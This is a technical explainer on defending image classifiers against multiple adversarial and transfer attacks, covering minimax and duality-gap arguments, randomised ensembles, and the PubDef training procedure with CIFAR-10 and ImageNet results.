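**Conflicting attacks.** Suppose half of all images show cats and half show dogs. Attack 1 turns every cat picture into the same image z and leaves dog pictures unchanged, while Attack 2 turns every dog picture into z and leaves cat pictures unchanged. A model must give z one label. If it labels z "cat", its accuracy is at best 100% under Attack 1 and 50% under Attack 2, and if it labels z "dog", these numbers are reversed. No single model, however large, can therefore guarantee more than 50%. Choosing between the best "cat" model and the best "dog" model by coin flip guarantees 75% on average, if the attacker must use one attack for all images.

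Nothing so extreme happened on CIFAR-10, where one model kept over 90% accuracy under all four attacks. But those attacks used the same algorithm and budget. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured a clear trade-off between different types of perturbation. With more than two classes, conflicts can make randomising the better choice even against an attacker who chooses image by image. Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed several data distributions where randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error.

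A single model can do worse than a random mix of models when it has too little capacity. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four data points and a defender limited to linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a straight line. The best single line has an error of 1/3 under attack, while a coin flip between two such lines has an error of 1/4. By their theorem, some vote between the two lines does at least as well as the coin flip, but that vote isn't a straight line, so this defender can't use it. A small network trained to resist many attacks could be in the same position, and its designer might do better with several small specialists.

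**One attack much harder than the rest.** In the example with one weight, replace the 4 in the second loss with a larger number c, so that small departures from t = 1 become more costly under Attack 2:

| c | Specialists at equilibrium | Uniform training | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.444 |
| 25 | 0.962 | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.826 |

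When the attacks are equally demanding, uniform training finds the best model and halves the specialists' loss. At c = 100 it has almost no advantage, because the steep loss dominates the average and makes the model nearly identical to the specialist for Attack 2. Better weights would still help considerably.

Uniform training can even have a higher worst-case loss than training on a single attack, if that attack does heavy damage whatever the defender does. Suppose the losses under Attacks 1 and 2 are t² and 2 + (t − 1)², so the loss under Attack 2 is always at least 2. Training on Attack 2 alone gives t = 1, with losses of 1 and 2. Uniform training gives t = 0.5, which raises the worst loss to 2.25. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports a similar limit in experiments with two types of perturbation. Training on both usually beat training on one,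 but not always, and the exceptions arose especially when the two attacks differed greatly in strength.

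## The lost minimax guarantee and what restores it

The specialists' game has the same value, 73.0%, whichever player commits first. In the complex game, where the defender chooses a network's weights, the minimax theorem no longer applies. Sitawarin and colleagues say this is because the reward is no longer linear in π, the mixture of attacks. They add that an equilibrium may exist, but that no efficient algorithm for computing it is known.

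### What is non-linear

PubDef's π stands both for the attacker's probabilities and for the weights in the training loss, and it helps to separate the two. Let q be the probabilities with which the attacker uses each attack, π the weights that the defender trains on, and A_i(θ) the accuracy under attack i of a model with weights θ. The defender's expected accuracy is

$$\sum_i q_i\, A_i(\theta(\pi))$$

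where θ(π) is the model that results from training on π. Once that model is finished, its accuracies are fixed numbers and the sum is linear in q. The sum is not linear in π, because training looks for a minimum, and the position of a minimum doesn't usually move in proportion to the weights.

In the one-weight example from the previous section, the losses are t² under Attack 1 and 4(t − 1)² under Attack 2. Training with weight π on Attack 1 gives

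$$t(\pi) = \frac{4(1-\pi)}{4-3\pi}$$

Under Attack 2, training on Attack 2 alone gives a loss of 0, training on Attack 1 alone gives 4, and training on an even mixture gives 0.16. If the loss were linear in π, training on the mixture would give 2, which is what the defender gets on average by tossing a coin between the two specialists. The non-linearity that breaks the theorem also allows mixture training to beat a random choice of specialist.

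The minimax theorem would apply again if the defender allowed only a finite list of training mixtures, as Sitawarin and colleagues note, but the number of models to train grows far too fast with the number of attacks. If every weight is a multiple of 0.1, four attacks have 286 possible mixtures, so the defender would train 286 models and solve a matrix game with 286 rows. With 264 attacks, there would be about 5 × 10^17 mixtures.

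### The best loss against a known mixture

Let L_i(θ) be a model's average loss under attack i. (The defender can add the clean loss to every L_i. Since the attack weights sum to 1, this gives PubDef's training loss.) If the attacker announces a mixture q, the lowest loss that the defender can achieve with a single model is

$$V(q) = \min_\theta \sum_i q_i\, L_i(\theta)$$

V is concave, because for each fixed θ the sum is linear in q, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. To see this directly, take two mixtures q and q′ and a number λ between 0 and 1:

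$$V(\lambda q + (1-\lambda) q') = \min_\theta \Big[\lambda \sum_i q_i L_i(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\sum_i q'_i L_i(\theta)\Big] \ge \lambda V(q) + (1-\lambda) V(q')$$

The inequality holds because the left side uses one model against both mixtures, while the right side can use a different model for each. A blend of two mixtures is therefore at least as hard to defend against as the two are on average.

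For any mixture q and any model θ,

$$V(q) \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\, L_i(\theta) \;\le\; \max_i L_i(\theta)$$

The first step holds because V(q) is the minimum over all models, and the second because an average can't exceed its largest term. The attacker can choose the q that makes the left end as high as possible, and the defender can choose the θ that makes the right end as low as possible, so

$$\max_q V(q) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_i L_i(\theta)$$

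This inequality, called weak duality, holds without any assumptions about the network. The attacker commits first on the left side, while on the right the defender commits first to a single model. The difference between the two sides is the duality gap, which the minimax theorem would have guaranteed to be zero.

The gap happens to be zero in the one-weight example, where V(q) = 4q(1 − q)/(4 − 3q) and q is the weight on Attack 1. V reaches its maximum of 4/9 at q = 2/3, and the worst loss of the best single model is also 4/9.

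### When no compromise exists

Now suppose that the defender can only choose one of the two specialists: t = 0, with losses of 0 and 4, or t = 1, with losses of 1 and 0. The best single model is t = 1, with a worst loss of 1. An attacker who commits first faces

$$V(q) = \min\{4(1-q),\; q\}$$

which is highest at q = 0.8, where it equals 0.8. The duality gap is 0.2.

With uniform training, the average loss is 2 for t = 0 and 0.5 for t = 1, so training gives t = 1. The worst loss for t = 1 is 1, so uniform training does worse here than the specialists' equilibrium, which has a loss of 0.8. Changing the training weights wouldn't help, because the defender can reach 0.8 only by randomising. Training gives t = 1 when Attack 1 has a weight below 0.8, and t = 0, whose worst loss is 4, when the weight is above 0.8.

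*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) shows more generally that randomness can help a model against an adversary who picks the worst input, although it doesn't improve expected performance on a fixed distribution of inputs. Randomness helps against the adversary if several models share the best possible worst-case loss and no input is bad for all of them.

### Bounds from a single training run

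Weak duality also gives the defender a way to judge a finished model without solving the game. Suppose that training on q found the best possible model for that mixture, θ_q. Its average loss is then V(q), so

$$\sum_i q_i L_i(\theta_q) \;\le\; \max_{q'} V(q') \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_i L_i(\theta) \;\le\; \max_i L_i(\theta_q)$$

The optimum lies between the model's average loss and its worst loss, whichever player commits first. If accuracy is used instead of loss, the optimum lies between the worst and average accuracy.

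PubDef's mixture-trained model has a worst accuracy of 90.4% on its four attacks and an average of 94.3%. The value of the complex game should therefore lie between 90.4% and 94.3%. Sitawarin and colleagues don't make this calculation, and its two ends are not equally secure. The lower end is a measurement. The upper end assumes that no other weights for the same network have a higher average accuracy under the four attacks, which could fail for several reasons:

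- Gradient descent may have stopped at a model that isn't the best one.
- The training loss is a stand-in for the error rate, and the two can favour different models.
- The training loss also includes clean images, so the defender may have given up some accuracy under attack.
- The network learned from training images, while the accuracies come from test images.

If another model averaged 95%, the upper end would rise to 95%. It probably can't rise much further, because an undefended model with the same architecture classifies only 96.3% of clean images correctly. If the assumption holds, better weights, randomising or any other use of this network could add at most 3.9 points on these four attacks.

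More training runs can narrow the range, but not always to a single value. In the one-weight example, uniform training puts the optimum between 0.40 and 0.64. A second run, with a weight of 0.7 on Attack 1, narrows this to between 0.442 (its average loss) and 0.543 (its worst loss). The optimum is 0.444. If only t = 0 and t = 1 are available, training on any mixture gives an average loss of at most 0.8 and a worst loss of at least 1, so the range can't be narrower than 0.8 to 1.

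### Convex losses

The gap disappears if the losses are convex in the weights. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) derive this in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* from a minimax theorem by Ky Fan, which assumes convexity for the minimising player and concavity for the maximising player instead of linearity. By Jensen's inequality, a single model with the average weights of several models can guarantee anything that randomising over them can.

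Deep networks don't satisfy this condition, but some smaller problems do. If a defender freezes a pretrained network and retrains only its last layer on stored attack images, the usual training loss is convex in that layer's weights, so the game has no duality gap. The best last layer may still not be very robust.

The result also applies to the training loss, but the defender ultimately cares about accuracy. Meunier and colleagues consider the convex case of limited use for this reason. They cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate when an attacker can alter the inputs.

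### Randomising over weights

The more general remedy is to let the defender randomise over network weights. The expected loss is then linear in the probabilities of the models, however complicated the relationship between a model's weights and its loss. Meunier and colleagues prove that this closes the gap even against a white-box attacker who can make any alteration within the budget. They assume that the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition, but not that it is convex. Since there are infinitely many models, an exact equilibrium may not exist, but the defender can get arbitrarily close to the value of the game.

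They illustrate this with points on a line. Half of the points lie at 0 and have the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and another answers +1 only to the right of 1/2. Under attack, either classifier alone is always wrong. Choosing between them by coin flip is wrong 75% of the time, because the attacker must move a point at 0 either left or right, and each move fools only one of the classifiers.

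But a classifier that always answers −1 is wrong only 50% of the time, which is better than the coin flip. It is equivalent to a vote that returns +1 only when both classifiers do, which never happens. This fits a theorem by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues that, with two classes, some deterministic vote does at least as well as a random choice among classifiers. The theorem also covers models with noise in their inputs or parameters, and they explicitly describe the larger set of deterministic classifiers that contains one at least as good.

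#### Why the gains are often small

Pinot and colleagues proved that a gap exists in a game where the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images. The penalty encourages the attacker to alter only images near the decision boundary, where an attack can succeed. The defender's best response is to change the labels in the region where those altered images end up, and the original attack is then no longer the best one. So no pair of a single model and a single attack is stable, and an attack designed to work on every classifier is never the most damaging attack on any particular one.

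To prove that randomising can beat any single model, they add a second model that is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. In their experiment, the defender used an adversarially trained network with probability 0.8 and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, with probability 0.2. They reported 55% accuracy for this mixture under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

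*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* reports that two groups have since broken this defence, and that an attacker can always fool the second network. The 55% figure therefore can't be right. The 42% figure implies that the attacker can fool the first network on 58% of images. Attacking the first network on those images succeeds with probability at least 0.8, and attacking the second network on the other 42% succeeds with probability 0.2. The error rate is then at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548, so accuracy is at most 45.2%. The theorem may still be correct, since it concerns an attacker subject to a penalty and doesn't specify the size of the improvement.

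Dbouk and Shanbhag also worked out exactly when randomising between two models helps against a white-box attacker. Let η₁ and η₂ be the models' error rates under attack. Let s be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either model, but can't fool both with the same alteration. The error rate of a coin flip between the models is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - s)$$

This is lower than the error rate of the better model exactly when s is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. For example, if the error rates are 50% and 54% and s is 20%, the coin flip has an error rate of 42%. If s is only 3%, the defender should always use the better model. An uneven split is never better than both of these options. (In the specialists' game, uneven splits can be optimal because the attacker must use one attack for all images, while this attacker picks a new alteration for each image.)

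The condition is easiest to meet when the models are equally robust. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) constructs such a case in a related game, in which people alter their own data to get a better decision. The classifiers all have the same parabolic boundary, rotated about the origin by different angles. By symmetry they have the same risk, so adding another to the mixture does not raise the average of their individual risks.

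With more models, randomising can help only up to a limit. If the error rates are η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, no random choice among the models has an error rate below the smallest η_k/k. Four models with error rates of 50% could at best reach 12.5%. Real ensembles fall far short of this because an alteration that fools one network often fools the others too. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four ResNet-18 networks specifically for random choice and reached 52.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.7% for one adversarially trained network. Meunier and colleagues gained a little over one point with their own method, which took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training for two networks and twelve times as long for four.

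### Finding the random mixture by repeated training

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, give an algorithm that finds a good random mixture using only ordinary training on weighted attacks. Suppose that there are m attacks and that all losses lie between 0 and 1. The defender repeats two steps for T rounds:

1. Set the weight of each attack i in proportion to

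$$\exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s<t} L_i(\theta_s)\Big)$$

2. Train a new model θ_t on the attacks with these weights.

Attacks that did more damage to the earlier models get more weight in the next round. At the end, the defender keeps all T models and draws one uniformly at random for each image. In the first round there are no earlier models, so the defender weights all attacks equally, which is in effect how PubDef trains its single model.

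Training doesn't have to be perfect. Let τ be the worst loss of the best single model, and suppose that each trained model's loss on its own mixture is at most α times the lowest possible. With η = √(ln m / 2T), Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_i(\theta_t) \;\le\; \alpha\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}}$$

The left side is the expected loss of the random choice under the most damaging attack.

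#### The proof

Let w_t be the attack weights in round t. The proof is a chain of four inequalities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tau &\ge \min_\theta \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_i w_{t,i}\, L_i(\theta) \\
&\ge \frac{1}{T}\sum_t V(w_t) \\
&\ge \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_t \sum_i w_{t,i}\, L_i(\theta_t) \\
&\ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_i(\theta_t) - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}}\right]
\end{aligned}$$

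The first line replaces the worst attack with an average over attacks, which can't be higher. The second allows a different model in each round, which can only lower the total. The third uses the assumption about training. The fourth uses the known property that, over T rounds, exponential weights do almost as much damage as the best single attack chosen in hindsight. Multiplying by α and rearranging gives the bound.

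No step requires the losses to be convex. Chen and colleagues show that the bound also holds with τ* in place of τ, where τ* is the lowest worst-case loss that a defender can guarantee by randomising. This value may be lower than τ.

The same chain shows that there is no duality gap when the defender randomises. Suppose training is perfect (α = 1). Since V is concave, its value at the average of all the w_t is at least the average of the V(w_t). An attacker who commits to that average mixture can therefore force a loss within √(2 ln m / T) of what the defender's T models guarantee. This difference vanishes as T grows, so max V(q) equals τ*. The duality gap for a single model is then τ − τ*, which is the amount the defender could gain by randomising.

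#### How many rounds the guarantee needs

With four attacks and 50 rounds, the error term is 0.24. If the losses are error rates and the best single model has a worst error rate of 6%, the theorem guarantees only a worst error rate of at most 30% after the defender has trained 50 networks. An error term of 0.01 would take almost 28,000 rounds. The number of rounds needed for a given error term grows slowly with the number of attacks, m, because m appears only inside a logarithm. With 264 attacks, the defender needs about four times as many rounds as with four.

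Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that is better when τ is small:

$$\alpha(1+\eta)\tau + \frac{2\ln m}{\eta T}$$

For τ = 0.06, perfect training and a step size η close to 1, it guarantees an error rate of about 18% after 50 rounds. These are worst-case figures. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm beat uniform weights with 50 rounds.

An example where the defender can choose only t = 0 or t = 1 shows the slow start. The losses are divided by 4 to bring them between 0 and 1, and the step size comes from the first bound. With T = 50, the weight on Attack 1 never reaches 0.8, so training picks t = 1 in every round and the worst loss stays at 1 on the original scale. With T = 500, training picks t = 1 for the first 211 rounds and then picks t = 0 in one round out of five. The final mixture contains 58 copies of t = 0 and 442 copies of t = 1, and its worst expected loss is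 0.88, closer to the equilibrium value of 0.8.

#### Replacing the random choice with an average

If the losses are convex in the weights, the defender can average the weights of all T models and get a single model with the same guarantee. For neural networks, Chen and colleagues average the predictions instead, which only requires the loss to be convex in the prediction, as the usual training loss is. Because that loss has no upper limit, the defender has to keep the predicted probabilities away from zero and rescale the loss to meet the theorem's conditions. The resulting classifier is deterministic but has to run all T networks on every image.

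The guarantee for the averaged predictions bounds the loss, and this implies a weaker guarantee on the error rate. When the averaged model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by ln 2. For example, an average loss of 0.1 under the worst attack would guarantee an error rate of at most about 14.4%.

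*Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (2023) cautions that the risk of a deterministic ensemble, which takes a vote among models, generally differs from the risk of drawing one model at random from the same mixture. The best mixture for a random draw may therefore not be the best for a vote.

#### Why a single model can be hard to find

Chen and colleagues also prove that finding a single solution with a nearly optimal worst case is NP-hard in general, even for someone who can solve the training problem perfectly for any mixture. (Their theorem allows an error of k/m, but the proof covers only 1/m.)

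In the proof, a solution is a set of k items, and each of m loss functions assigns a loss to every item. Each loss function has k decoy items, which have a high loss under that function and zero loss under all the others. For any mixture of the loss functions, choosing the decoys for the least likely one minimises the expected loss, but that choice does badly in the worst case. Finding a solution that does well in the worst case means solving set packing, which is NP-hard, and knowing the best solution for every mixture doesn't help.

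The proof shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can turn mixture training into the best single model for every possible set of losses. It uses artificial loss functions, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for image classifiers.

### Why worst-case accuracy needs no equilibrium

A defender with one finished model can state a guarantee without any of these methods by testing the model against every attack on the list and reporting the lowest accuracy. No mixture of those attacks can push the expected accuracy below that, because the expected accuracy under a mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies under each attack. For PubDef's model and its four attacks, the lowest accuracy is 90.4%.

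Sitawarin and colleagues evaluate PubDef this way on the full list of 264 attacks. They assume that the attacker knows the defender's strategy and picks the most damaging pair of source model and algorithm. Solving the complex game would show whether another model could do better, but it wouldn't change the worst-case accuracy of the model they have.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker uses the same attack for every image. If the attacker could pick the most damaging of the four attacks for each image, the four error rates could add up, and the defender would be guaranteed only 77.3% accuracy.

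## Choosing the source models and running the training

Before a defender can weight attacks, they have to decide which attacks to include. Sitawarin and colleagues had 24 public models for each dataset and trained on attacks from only three or four of them, all computed with PGD. Of the differences among source models that they considered, including architecture and data augmentation, the training procedure had the largest effect on the defence. They therefore sorted the models by how their developers had trained them:

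| Group | What the developers trained the models on | Models available for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary images | 12 |
| ℓ∞-adversarial | Attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel | 4 |
| ℓ2-adversarial | Attacks with a limit on the overall (Euclidean) size of the change | 4 |
| Corruption-robust | Images prepared to build resistance to noise, blur and similar damage | 4 |

RobustBench has no ℓ2 models for ImageNet or CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes), so those datasets have only three groups.

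### The procedure

1. From each robust group, take the public model that best resists the group's own kind of attack or damage. From the normal group, take any model.
2. Run ten steps of PGD on each source model for every training image. Repeat this from four random starting points and store all the results.
3. Train one model on the clean images and the stored attack images.
4. Test that model against transfer attacks from every public model. If another model in a group produces much more damaging attacks than the chosen one, swap it in and train again.

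Sitawarin and colleagues don't say how large a difference justifies a swap. They made no swaps on CIFAR-10 and one on each of the other datasets. The test in step 4 uses every public model, so a model can influence the choice of sources even if the defender never trains on attacks generated from it.

They used these settings:

| | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture of the target | WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-50 |
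| Epochs (passes through the training data) | 200 | 50 |
| Images per batch | 2,048 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Augmentation | Padding and cropping | Cropping with resizing, flipping, colour changes |

Augmentation means changing the training images at random so that the model doesn't memorise them. PubDef augments the images before computing the attacks and again when they enter training. The second round adds CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and adjusts the label accordingly. On ImageNet, the second round must not shrink the visible part of the image too far, since the first round has already cropped it. Other learning rates and weight decays made little difference.

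For the two CIFAR datasets, each training step uses one attack strategy, drawn at random with equal probability, and one of its four stored versions. Over many steps, this amounts to training on the uniform mixture. The four versions keep the model from overfitting to a particular perturbation, but they aren't essential. With a single version, worst-case accuracy fell by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on ImageNet. Using eight versions raised it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.

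The number of versions matters more for storage. Four sources and four versions make 16 altered copies of the training set. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, these take up about 2.5 gigabytes uncompressed. For ImageNet, with three sources, four versions and 1.28 million images of 224 by 224 pixels, the total is about 2.3 terabytes. Keeping only one version would cut this to 0.6 terabytes. The defender should use a lossless file format, because JPEG compression removes fine detail and can disrupt small perturbations. *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the existing defences for this reason.

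### Which groups matter

Sitawarin and colleagues measured what each group contributes by leaving out one source at a time on CIFAR-10. Worst-case accuracy here is accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 attack strategies.

| Sources used in training | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 96.1% | 88.6% | – |
| No normal model | 95.4% | 83.4% | −5.2 |
| No ℓ∞ model | 95.3% | 80.6% | −8.0 |
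| No ℓ2 model | 95.0% | 60.1% | −28.5 |
| No corruption-robust model | 94.9% | 56.9% | −31.7 |

In every case, the most damaging attack came from the group that was left out. Leaving out a source also didn't improve clean accuracy, so the only benefit to the defender is a shorter calculation.

These models had three sources instead of four, which could explain part of the loss. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, replacing the missing source with a second model from one of the remaining groups. They tried all three possible replacements and reported the best result. They say their overall conclusion didn't change, though the loss from omitting the corruption-robust group became noticeably smaller.

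Training on the ℓ2 source or the corruption-robust source alone gave a worst-case accuracy above 55%, about as good as the 56.9% from training on all three sources other than the corruption-robust one. The ℓ2 source also gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from the ℓ∞ group, and the corruption-robust source did the same against attacks from the normal group. But training on the ℓ∞ source gave little robustness to attacks from the ℓ2 group. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that attacks from the normal and ℓ∞ groups behave like subsets of the attacks from the other two groups, but they don't know why.

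#### Random choice

They also trained models on randomly chosen sources, 30 for each method of drawing them:

| How the defender chose the sources | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole list | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| At random, one from each group | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| By the procedure above | 88.6% | 50.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the fully random choice did worse than the best public adversarially trained model of the same architecture, which had a worst-case accuracy of 68.8%. This is probably because half of the 24 models are normally trained. The paper describes the random draw in two conflicting ways, but the probabilities it reports fit a draw in which all 24 models are equally likely. Four models drawn this way cover all four groups only 7% of the time. About 74% of draws miss the ℓ2 group, the corruption-robust group or both, and missing these groups lowers accuracy the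 most.

On CIFAR-100, covering every group made almost no difference. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that a random draw covers all three groups 21% of the time. But the other 79% of draws miss at least one group, so coverage probably matters less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The evidence for the grouping is strongest on the dataset that has an ℓ2 group.

The choice within each group matters on both datasets, since the full procedure beat a random pick from each group by 11.3 and 6.6 points. It is less clear that the most robust model is the right pick, because Sitawarin and colleagues didn't compare it with a deliberately chosen weaker one. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended source models produced better attacks on defended targets, on average, than undefended ones did, whether the defended source was the least robust, the median or the most robust. The swap test in step 4 is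 therefore worth running even when the first choices look obvious.

### Uniform over which list?

Adding more sources from the same groups helped very little. When Sitawarin and colleagues went from 4 sources to 8, 12 or all 24, worst-case accuracy rose by about 1 point and clean accuracy fell by about 1 point. In a separate experiment with randomly chosen sources, more sources again brought diminishing gains, but clean accuracy didn't change. The drop in clean accuracy may therefore be specific to the sources they picked.

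A uniform mixture gives every source model equal weight, so the defender's choice of models determines how much weight each group gets. With one source per group, each of the four groups gets a quarter of the attack weight. With all 24 models, the normal group gets half and each of the others gets a sixth.

The one-weight example from earlier sections, with losses of t² and 4(t − 1)², shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the defender finds three public attacks, but two of them are practically the same:

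| Attacks on the list | Weight on Attack 1 | Resulting model | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1/2 | t = 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 2/3 | t = 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1/3 | t = 0.889 | 0.790 |

Listing Attack 1 twice happens to produce the best single model, but listing Attack 2 twice removes nearly all of the advantage over the specialists' equilibrium, which has a loss of 0.80. If a defender downloads every public model, the people who uploaded them determine how often each attack is listed.

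On CIFAR-10, raising the weight on normal models from a quarter to a half did no visible harm, but giving a group no weight lost up to 31.7 points. The defender should therefore check for missing groups before adjusting the balance among those included.

### What the training costs

Sitawarin and colleagues estimate PubDef's training time as

$$16T + 0.2NT$$

where N is the number of epochs and T is the time for one epoch of ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training takes NT.

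The first term is the time needed to generate the attacks. Running PGD on every image takes up most of an ordinary adversarial epoch, so one pass of ten-step PGD over the images takes about T. Four sources and four versions require 16 such passes.

The second term is the computation for the training itself. In an ordinary adversarial epoch, each image needs ten gradient calculations for PGD and one for updating the weights. PubDef needs two, one for the clean image and one for the stored attack image. The ratio is 2/11, or about 0.18, which is close to the 0.2 in the formula. Training on images from all the sources at every step, as some versions of the loss require, takes more computation.

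| Epochs | Ordinary adversarial training | PubDef, four versions | PubDef, one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20T | 20T | 8T |
| 50 | 50T | 26T | 14T |
| 200 | 200T | 56T | 44T |

With four versions, PubDef takes less computation than ordinary adversarial training only beyond 20 epochs. But the defender does the computation in the first term only once, however many models they train. Training five models for 50 epochs each takes 66T, compared with 250T for ordinary adversarial training. Swapping a source in step 4 adds 4T to generate the new source's attacks and 10T to train for another 50 epochs.

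Using all 24 sources would raise the first term to 96T. At 50 epochs the total would be 106T, four times that of the four-source model, for a gain of about one point in worst-case accuracy. PubDef's total is low largely because it uses so few sources.

The formula also assumes that every source takes about as much computation to run as the target, which can be far from true. The CIFAR-10 list includes three WideResNet-70-16 models, one in the ℓ∞ group and two in the ℓ2 group. The numbers in the name are the depth and a multiplier for the width. Computation grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width, so each PGD step on one of these models takes about five times as long as on a WideResNet-34-10. If two of the four sources were this large and the others matched the target, the first term would be about 50T. PubDef would then take more computation than ordinary adversarial training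 at 50 epochs (60T against 50T), though still much less at 200 (90T against 200T).

#### When the stored images stop being useful

The savings disappear if the defender has to keep generating new attacks. Computing a fresh attack from one random source at every step would take about 1.2T per epoch, or 60T over 50 epochs, which is more than ordinary adversarial training.

When someone publishes an important new model, the defender can generate attacks from that model alone and keep the attacks already stored. A larger perturbation budget or a different image resolution means generating all the attacks again. Storing white-box attacks doesn't help, because they change with every update to the target.

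### Ensemble adversarial training

Training on attacks from fixed models is older than PubDef. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proposed it to solve a problem with adversarial training on ImageNet, where developers had been using single-gradient-step attacks to save time. A network can lower its loss on such attacks by making its own gradients misleading, which weakens the attacks it trains on.

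This had happened to an adversarially trained Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network. Its error rate was 26.6% under a single-step white-box attack, but 36.3% when the researchers computed the same attack on an undefended network and transferred it. Knowing the weights should help an attacker, so the low white-box error rate overstated the network's robustness. When the researchers added a small random step before the white-box attack, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

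A fixed source model prevents this, because the network being trained can't affect the attacks. In ensemble adversarial training, the developer replaces half of each batch with attack images. The source for each batch is chosen at random from several fixed models and the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues noted that a developer could compute the fixed models' gradients in advance, although they didn't do so.

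They tested Inception v3 with 20 transfer attacks from models that they had kept out of training:

| Sources of the training attacks | Clean error | Worst error under transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| The network itself | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| The network itself and two fixed models | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| The network itself and three fixed models | 24.2% | 33.4% |

Adding the third fixed model lowered the worst error by 0.6 points, which is within sampling error for 10,000 test images, and raised the clean error by the same amount. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attacks from the network being trained, and that the diversity of the attacks added little. In PubDef's ablations, however, leaving out one source could reduce accuracy by 30 points. The fixed models in the earlier experiment were all normally trained networks with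 different architectures, so the two results are consistent if a second architecture adds little but a second training method can add a lot.

An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% average accuracy under the other entrants' attacks. But the abstract of a later version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) adds that more elaborate transfer attacks could significantly reduce the models' accuracy.

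Unlike this method, PubDef uses PGD instead of single-step attacks, includes robust models among its sources, and never uses the target as a source. The last difference allows a developer to store every attack image before training starts.

### Defences from 2026

The recent defence most similar to PubDef is for deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) made attack images from the training set and used them for 20% of the training data, with equal shares from each source model. They then attacked the detectors with images made using models with other architectures. Averaged over three attack algorithms, the attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time against undefended detectors. Training on PGD images from the detector's own architecture reduced this to 34.2%, and dividing the same number of images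 among several architectures reduced it to 14.4%.

Using different architectures helped a great deal here, unlike in the ImageNet experiment. However, the test attacks came from the same five networks as the training attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detectors would resist attacks from a new network. The benefit also almost disappeared on a different collection of deepfakes, where the attacks' success rate was 55.8% without the defence and 54.1% with it.

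Liu and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to clean up images before they reach it. They generate attack images from ten fixed models during training, with budgets that vary at random, but a developer could also store the images. On Mini-ImageNet, which has a hundred classes, they tested PGD attacks from a network not used in training. Accuracy was 63.6% after training on one source and 67.6% after training on sources drawn at random from the ten. Under attacks from the original single source, the broader training lowered accuracy slightly, from 71.3% to 69.9%. A schedule that favours switching between dissimilar models did better than the random draw in both tests.

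All ten source models were convolutional networks, which left the defence measurably weaker against an attack from a very different architecture. Liu and colleagues tested the defence on images made with a variant of PGD on a vision transformer. These images were fairly weak, since an undefended classifier still got 34.1% of them right, compared with 1.2% of images from a convolutional network outside the list. With the full defence, though, accuracy was lower on the transformer's images (65.9%) than on the convolutional network's (68.8%).

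PubDef's four groups may therefore be the wrong ones for another task. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) built 60 detectors by combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Under a standard suite of attacks, using a source model with the same architecture as the target raised the success rate most, by 22.3 points. Under an attack designed to survive small rotations and shifts, shared pretraining and shared training data mattered most, adding 21.3 and 19.0 points.

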